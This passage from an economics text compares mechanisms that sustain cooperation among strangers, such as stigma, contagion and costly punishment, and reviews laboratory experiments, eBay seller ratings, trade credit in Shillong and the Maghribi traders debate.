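| Direct reciprocity | How this partner treated them before | δ ≥ g/(1 + g) in a fixed pair, far more if partners change | The victim, who also loses the relationship | Can end one relationship |
| Stigma, in the two-meeting model | One bit about the current partner | At least g/(1 + g), along with enough honest people | Nobody, if the marked partner would defect anyway | Costs one person the next partner's trust, and may spread if that person is honest |
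| Contagion | Only their own experience | Rises with the logarithm of the population | Everyone, including the innocent | Ends all cooperation unless there is an amnesty |
| Costly punishment | Who cheated | None on the part of the offender | The punisher | Harms an innocent person and wastes the punisher's effort |
| Refusal to deal | The partner's own past actions | About g/(1 + g) if nearly everyone has a clear record | Nobody, if refusing is no worse than mutual defection | Excludes one person until the mark expires |

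A fixed pair works better than a community when cheating is very tempting or honest dealings often fail. To be worthwhile, a community has to offer some other advantage, such as a wider choice of specialists. Suppose this advantage makes every payoff 10 per cent larger and joint efforts succeed 90 per cent of the time. When g = 0.2, the community is better whether or not people can refuse to deal. When g = 0.5, it is better only if they can refuse, and when g = 2, the pair is better either way. Fudenberg and Wolitzky conclude that communities are relatively good at supporting low-stakes dealings, such as giving advice or recommending someone for a job.

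Stigma is most useful when partners change, careers are short and someone can verify what happened. If people can refuse a partner, a list of past defections is enough, and it is easier to keep than a record of who provoked whom. Neighbours who share a well, or firms with only one possible supplier, often cannot refuse, so they need a record that separates cheating from justified punishment.

Contagion suits only small groups without names or records, in which people can be nearly certain that nobody defects by nature. Costly punishment is most useful against people with no future in the group, since they have no cooperation left to lose. Punishers must then be angry enough to act without reward, or an institution must pay them.

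## Evidence from experiments and from markets

Laboratory experimenters can control how often partners meet and what they know about each other, so they can separate mechanisms that occur together in real markets. In most experiments, strangers who have no records of each other's past behavior soon stop cooperating. Records can restore much of the cooperation, especially if a bad mark can only mean that someone betrayed a partner's trust. Market studies cover higher stakes and longer periods, but their results usually have several possible explanations.

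### Strangers without records

Duffy and Ochs tested whether the threat of contagion is enough to make strangers cooperate in *Cooperative Behavior and the Frequency of Social Interaction* (2008). Groups of 14 students played a prisoner's dilemma in which each player got 20 cents if both cooperated and 10 cents if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 30 cents and the cooperator got nothing. In the notation used earlier, g and ℓ are both 1. After each round, the game continued with probability 0.9, which has the same effect as a discount factor of 0.9.

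In some sessions, partners stayed together for a whole game. In others, the computer formed new pairs every round and nobody learned who their partner was. With these payoffs, contagion can in theory sustain full cooperation in groups of up to 30. Some groups with changing partners also received a little information about each new partner:

| Matching and information | Cooperation in the very first round | In all rounds | In the second half of the session |
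|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed partners | 48% | 55% | 63% |
| Changing partners, no information | 43% | 7.5% | 4.5% |
| Changing partners, average payoff in the partner's last meeting | 52% | 18% | 17% |
| Changing partners, partner's last action | 43% | 17% | 14% |

People cooperated at similar rates at first whether or not they would keep the same partner, and the rates diverged as they gained experience. When Duffy and Ochs switched groups from fixed to changing partners halfway through a session, cooperation collapsed immediately. Groups that switched from changing to fixed partners soon began to cooperate. In groups of six, where defection would spread back to the original cheat much sooner than in larger groups, people with changing partners still cooperated only 15 per cent of the time.

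Camera and Casari (2009), in *Cooperation Among Strangers Under the Shadow of the Future*, found much more cooperation in groups of four. Subjects cooperated 60 per cent of the time without any record, and cooperation increased with experience. But the conditions were more favorable. The game continued with probability 0.95, and the gain from cheating and the loss from being cheated were each only a third of what cooperation was worth (g = ℓ = 1/3). In groups of 14 with the same payoffs, cooperation fell to 24 per cent.

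People in the groups of four cooperated less with everyone after meeting a defector, as contagion requires. However, about 40 per cent of choices did not fit the rule of always defecting after meeting a defector. Contagion may therefore explain some of the cooperation in very small groups, but these experiments give little reason to expect it to work in a town.

### Named histories in small groups

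Camera and Casari also gave some groups more information, or a way to punish. In one treatment, people could see everyone's past actions but not who had taken them. In another, each history had an identification number attached. In a third, people had no records but could pay 5 points to take 10 from their current partner. Each treatment had 40 subjects, who played five games each:

| Treatment | Cooperation in the first round of each game | In all rounds | Share of the possible gains achieved |
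|---|---|---|---|
| No record | 74% | 60% | 60% |
| Everyone's actions, without identities | 71% | 59% | 59% |
| No record, paid punishment | 85% | 74% | 65% |
| Everyone's actions, with identities | 87% | 82% | 82% |

Knowing that somebody in the group had defected did not increase cooperation, but knowing who had defected increased it by 22 percentage points. People mostly used the identities to remember who had cheated them personally, and defected when they met that person again. They largely ignored what their partner had done to others, so the increase is not strong evidence for community enforcement.

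The payoffs explain why that was enough. According to the formula for direct reciprocity with changing partners, retaliation by the victim alone can deter cheating in a group of four with a continuation probability of 0.95 for any g up to about 6.3, and the actual g was only 0.33. Players who met each other every third round on average did not need others to punish cheaters for them, so this experiment provides little evidence about what happens when people never meet again.

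Duffy and Ochs's larger groups come closer to that situation. With 14 people and a continuation probability of 0.9, retaliation by the victim could deter cheating only for g up to 0.69, even if people recognized each other. In the experiment, g was 1. But the record was a poor substitute for a stigma because it showed only a partner's last action. Such a first-order record cannot support cooperation in a strict equilibrium in a very large population when g and ℓ are equal, as they were here. A record that distinguished justified from unjustified defections might have worked better, so the low cooperation rate of 17 per cent is not evidence that stigma fails.

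### A record that only shows betrayals

*Social Norms, Information and Trust among Strangers* (Duffy, Xie and Lee, 2011) uses a game that avoids this ambiguity. An investor can keep 35 points or entrust them to a trustee, in which case they grow to 100. The trustee can then return 45 and keep 55, or keep all 100. Trustees choose only after an investor has trusted them, so a record of keeping all the points always means that they betrayed someone. Investors have no record, so they can refuse to trust a cheat without damaging their own reputation.

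Three investors and three trustees met in changing pairs, and the game continued with probability 0.8 after each round. The same people played under two or three conditions, in different orders. The table gives the share of meetings in which the investor trusted and the trustee returned the 45 points:

| Order of conditions | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| No record, then last action | 30% | 61% | |
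| Last action, then no record | 35% | 38% | |
| No record, then full record, then full record for sale | 43% | 79% | 80% |
| Full record, then no record, then full record for sale | 77% | 26% | 50% |

A full record worked in both orders, although only three groups played each order. Seeing the last action helped only people who had already played the game without any information. In theory, a short record might be weaker because a trustee can repair a bad reputation by returning the money once, so the last action reveals little about whether that person will be honest next time.

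Duffy and colleagues also ran games that everyone knew would end after five rounds. Backward induction rules out contagion as a way to sustain trust in such games. Yet without a record, investors and trustees cooperated in 38 per cent of meetings, about as often as when the end was uncertain. Trust without records therefore probably came from something such as ordinary honesty or optimism, rather than from fear that one defection would set off others.

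The condition in which the record was for sale produced a puzzle. A look at the trustee's history cost 2 points, and avoiding a cheat saved an investor 35, so for someone who would otherwise trust blindly, looking was worthwhile if more than about 6 per cent of trustees were cheats. But only about a quarter of investors looked. If all the others had trusted blindly, a purely self-interested trustee would have returned the money only if at least 56 per cent of investors looked. (A trustee who always returns can expect 275 points in total. One who always cheats gets 100 at once and another 100 from each later investor who doesn't look.)

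Trustees still returned the money 82 to 89 per cent of the time. They did not know whether their investor had checked the record, so they may have overestimated the risk of detection. Some may also have been honest anyway. Neither explanation fits the assumption that everyone calculates correctly and cares only about money, but both are encouraging for people who run reputation systems, since a record might deter cheating even if most people do not consult it.

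### Whether people consider the reason for a defection

The stigma norm requires people to treat someone who betrayed a cooperator differently from someone who refused to help a cheat. Gaudeul, Keser and Müller (2019) examined whether people do this in *The Evolution of Morals under Indirect Reciprocity*. In each meeting, a person decides whether to give something up to help a partner who cannot return the favor. The person can see whether the partner helped in the previous round, and whether whoever the partner met in that round had helped someone in the round before it.

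This produces four possible histories. A strategy specifies whether to help a partner with each history, so there are 16 strategies. One is to help everybody except a person who refused someone with a good record, which is close to the rule that separates a stigma from a count of defections. In the theoretical part of the paper, this strategy is central to the equilibria that support cooperation, but it never takes over the whole population, and people with different moral rules continue to coexist.

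In the experiment, more than 75 per cent of subjects used one of the four strategies that can be part of these equilibria, compared with about 25 per cent if they had chosen among the 16 at random. The mixture of strategies also changed in the predicted direction when helping became more expensive relative to its benefit. These results are evidence that many people can use second-order information, but not that they all agree on when a refusal is justified. In the stigma model everyone applies the same rule, so such disagreement would weaken the punishment.

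Alternatively, an institution can make the judgment and show people only the resulting label. In *An experimental test of the efficacy of a simple reputation mechanism*, Stahl (2013) tested Kandori's version of this idea in a laboratory prisoner's dilemma with random matching.

### Whether victims report

A record also depends on someone reporting the offense, and in the two-meeting model the victim gains nothing by reporting it. In *Reputation Transmission without Benefit to the Reporter*, Kamei and Putterman (2015) tested whether people would report when doing so was expensive and brought them no material benefit. Most cooperators still paid to report a partner who had defected.

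This makes it more plausible that the honest old people in the stigma model would report betrayals on principle. But it doesn't solve the problem of false reports, and people who will pay to expose a cheat in a laboratory may be less willing to expose a relative, a neighbour or a powerful firm.

### Reputation and paid punishment together

In Camera and Casari's experiment, allowing people to pay to punish others increased cooperation by 15 percentage points but the gains from cooperation by only 6, because each punishment removed a combined 15 points from the earnings of the punisher and the person punished. Cooperators paid to punish in 58 per cent of their encounters with defectors. In theory they did not need to, since they could punish by withholding cooperation, and a self-interested person would not have paid.

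The punishment seems to have worked mainly through its effect on the victims. Victims who paid to punish cooperated in the next round 76 per cent of the time, compared with 47 per cent for those who did not. Defectors cooperated next time in 35 per cent of cases if a cooperator had just punished them, and in 24 per cent if they had escaped punishment. After controlling for other influences, Camera and Casari found only mixed evidence that punishment made defectors more cooperative. Victims who could punish the culprit directly had less reason to take out their anger on the next stranger, so punishment interrupted the spread of defection. These comparisons are not conclusive, because people who choose to punish may be more cooperative to begin with.

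Rockenbach and Milinski (2006) compared reputation and punishment more directly in *The efficient interaction of indirect reciprocity and costly punishment*. Their subjects contributed to a common fund and could also build a reputation that affected whether others helped them. When reputation was available, subjects paid to punish others much less often, but they punished the worst free riders more severely. Given a choice, they preferred having both reputation and punishment.

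This supports the view that withholding help can replace much costly punishment. It also suggests that withholding help and punishment have different uses, since refusing to help someone later may be too weak a response to a serious offense. But the setting was a group project, in which withholding a contribution hurts everyone in the group. In the two-person prisoner's dilemma, a partner can defect against the offender alone, so there may be less need for costly punishment.

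### Overlapping generations in the laboratory

Most of these experiments replace finite lives with a constant chance that the game will end for everybody, so nobody is young or old. The few that include overlapping generations have had less encouraging results.

Offerman and colleagues had people play the gift-giving game described earlier. Their subjects did not use the link between generations to sustain giving. When the experimenters recommended a grim trigger strategy, under which people give only as long as everyone before them gave, a substantial share of subjects, though not all, adopted something like it. Part of the difficulty therefore seems to be discovering the norm and expecting others to follow it. A recommendation may help with both, which is consistent with the importance of expectations in the stigma model.

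*An experiment on cooperation in ongoing organizations* (2018) tested Cremer's idea that replacing members one at a time helps an organization to cooperate. Some two-member organizations replaced one member each period, and others replaced both together. Newcomers who joined an existing member responded to the organization's history, as the theory requires. But this was not enough to increase cooperation substantially, so the experiment provided at best weak support for Cremer's idea.

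These results count against the assumption that people will find a cooperative equilibrium just because one exists. They are less informative about stigma, because a person who meets a marked partner can enforce the norm without sacrificing anything.

### How many people are honest

The stigma model also requires a large share of honest people. Experimenters can't assign honesty to their subjects, and estimates of the honest share depend heavily on how one measures honesty.

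In three of their sessions, Duffy and Ochs first asked subjects how many of the other 13 would have to cooperate before they would cooperate themselves in a single meeting. One third of the 42 subjects said they never would. The others, whom Duffy and Ochs call conditional cooperators, required eight cooperators on average. Only 26 per cent of all subjects cooperated in that meeting.

The game had a temptation payoff of b = 2, and at that payoff the stigma model has a threshold at an honest share of about one half. If the honest share were 26 per cent, no strategic young person would cooperate. If all the conditional cooperators counted as honest, the share would be 67 per cent, and every patient strategic person would cooperate with clear partners. The experiment could therefore support opposite predictions about the effect of a stigma.

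Neither number measures honesty well in the model's sense. Honest agents cooperate with any partner whose record is clear, however many others cooperate, while conditional cooperators do so only if they expect most people to cooperate. Conditional cooperators showed little commitment in later rounds with changing partners, where they cooperated only 6.5 per cent of the time, compared with 1.4 per cent among people who had said they would never cooperate.

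Experimenters could avoid the problem by having computers play a known share of honest agents and giving everyone else two meetings, one when young and one when old. With b = 2, raising that share from 40 to 60 per cent should move strategic young people from no cooperation to full cooperation, if they are patient and understand the game. The designs above test the parts of the mechanism separately, since none combines short overlapping lives, a one-bit mark and partners who never meet again.

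### A first negative rating on eBay

Cabral and Hortaçsu (2010), in *The Dynamics of Seller Reputation*, followed eBay sellers over time. Weekly sales grew by about 5 per cent before a seller's first negative rating and shrank by about 8 per cent afterwards. Later negative ratings arrived about 25 per cent faster than the first and had much less effect on sales.

The size of the first effect is consistent with buyers treating a clear record as a separate category, as people do in the stigma model. Later complaints arrived faster, which also fits sellers making less effort when they have less reputation left to protect. Sellers with worse reputations were more likely to leave the market. Just before leaving, sellers received more negative ratings than their career average, which resembles the model's prediction that people stop cooperating when they are old.

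However, a poor rating can also be a sign that a seller is disorganized, inexperienced or unable to get reliable stock. Buyers who avoid that seller may be choosing better service, with no intention to punish. A struggling business may receive more complaints, lose sales and close even if its owner never decides to cheat. We therefore can't tell from the effect on sales whether buyers are punishing cheating or avoiding poor service.

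A seller who expects to lose customers after a complaint has an incentive to avoid complaints, whether buyers are responding to dishonesty or to poor service. But if complaints mostly reflect low skill or bad luck, losing sales will not make sellers more honest and may drive out people who did nothing wrong. The bankruptcy-flag studies discussed earlier have a similar problem, because a default can be a sign of poor prospects as well as of unwillingness to repay.

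### Trade credit in Shillong

The Iewduh market in Shillong, northeastern India, seems a promising place to look for community enforcement. Retailers buy goods on credit from wholesalers, courts are of little use, and traders belong to several communities with their own languages and cultures. In *Community Membership and Reciprocity in Lending*, Tomy and Wittenberg-Moerman (2021) surveyed 503 traders, including 146 wholesalers, and collected data on 1,230 relationships between wholesalers and retailers.

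One study compared how the same wholesaler treated retailers from different communities. Wholesalers were 11.5 per cent more likely to give credit to retailers from their own community and, when they gave it, lent them 8 per cent more. These retailers also defaulted 13.6 per cent less.

Tomy and Wittenberg-Moerman found that wholesalers were less likely to repossess goods from defaulting retailers in their own community or deny them future credit, and that they did not publicize the defaults. Publicizing a default might look like bad taste if other members thought the retailer had fallen on hard times. If stigma were the explanation, one would instead expect wholesalers to warn each other about these retailers and refuse them further credit.

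Tomy and Wittenberg-Moerman attribute the pattern to a norm of mutual insurance, in which traders help members of their community because they may need help themselves when their income falls. Wholesalers without a stable source of income, who depend most on such help, lent 17 per cent more to retailers from their own community. Those who also ran a retail business, and so might need credit themselves, lent 42 per cent more. Preferential lending was also stronger among wholesalers who met members of their community more often at social events.

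Reputation still matters here, but mainly the lender's, which improves when the lender is generous. This fits the earlier argument for forgiving a mark that often results from bad luck, such as a poor season.

The evidence is weaker on why retailers repay. Retailers with little education or no stable income depend more on their community, but Tomy and Wittenberg-Moerman did not find that these characteristics explained who defaulted. Wholesalers also ask others in their community about its retailers, so news of bad behavior may spread without a public accusation. A survey of existing relationships could also easily miss an effective threat of exclusion. The study is evidence against open stigma as the explanation for lending in this market, but it doesn't rule out a less public form of reputation.

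### The Maghribi traders

The best-known historical case is the Maghribi traders, Jewish merchants who did business around the Mediterranean in the eleventh century. They relied on agents in distant ports to receive and sell their goods, and an agent could easily steal some of the proceeds. The economic historian Avner Greif argued that the merchants solved this problem by forming a coalition whose members shared information and refused to employ anyone who had cheated one of them.

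Gaudeul and colleagues point out that Greif's account includes a rule about justified defection. If a known cheat later worked as a merchant and his agents cheated him, the coalition would not count this against them. The record therefore had to show whom an agent had cheated, as the stigma does in the two-meeting model, and whether that person was already in bad standing, as Kandori's labels do.

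Greif also explained why joining the boycott was in a merchant's own interest. An honest agent could expect other members to hire him in the future and would lose that prospect by cheating. A known cheat had no such prospect to lose, so a merchant would have to pay him more to keep him honest. In one of Greif's examples, merchants as far away as Sicily stopped dealing with an agent in Jerusalem accused of embezzlement, and resumed business only after he had compensated the victim.

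Jeremy Edwards and Sheilagh Ogilvie disputed this in *Contract enforcement, institutions, and social capital* (2012). They argued that none of Greif's examples showed that a coalition punished cheats collectively, and that the Maghribis used courts to enforce agreements. Reputation mattered to the Maghribis, as it does to most merchants, but as a supplement to the law.

Greif replied in *The Maghribi traders: a reappraisal?* (2012) that many of the court cases Edwards and Ogilvie cited were about matters such as taxes and inheritance, for which legal procedures were compulsory. He analyzed hundreds of surviving documents and concluded that courts had only a marginal role in relations between merchants and their overseas agents. He also accused them of misreading their sources.

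The reply works better against the claim about courts than against the doubt about collective punishment. Even if merchants seldom sued their agents, each might have relied on long relationships with a few trusted people, without expecting anyone else to punish a cheat. Cases in which outsiders cut ties with an accused agent are more relevant, but there are few of them. Their scarcity is hard to interpret, because if the threat of a boycott deterred cheating, merchants would seldom have had to carry it out.

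Duffy and Ochs suggest that their experiment supports the view that medieval trade needed institutions to make reputations public. Their results make it less likely that anonymous contagion could have sustained such trade. But the results don't show whether a merchant coalition, a court or a network of long partnerships did so, because the Maghribis knew each other's names, wrote letters and often dealt with the same people for years. Those long partnerships also make the Maghribis a poor test of a mechanism designed for people who meet once, even if Greif is right about the coalition.
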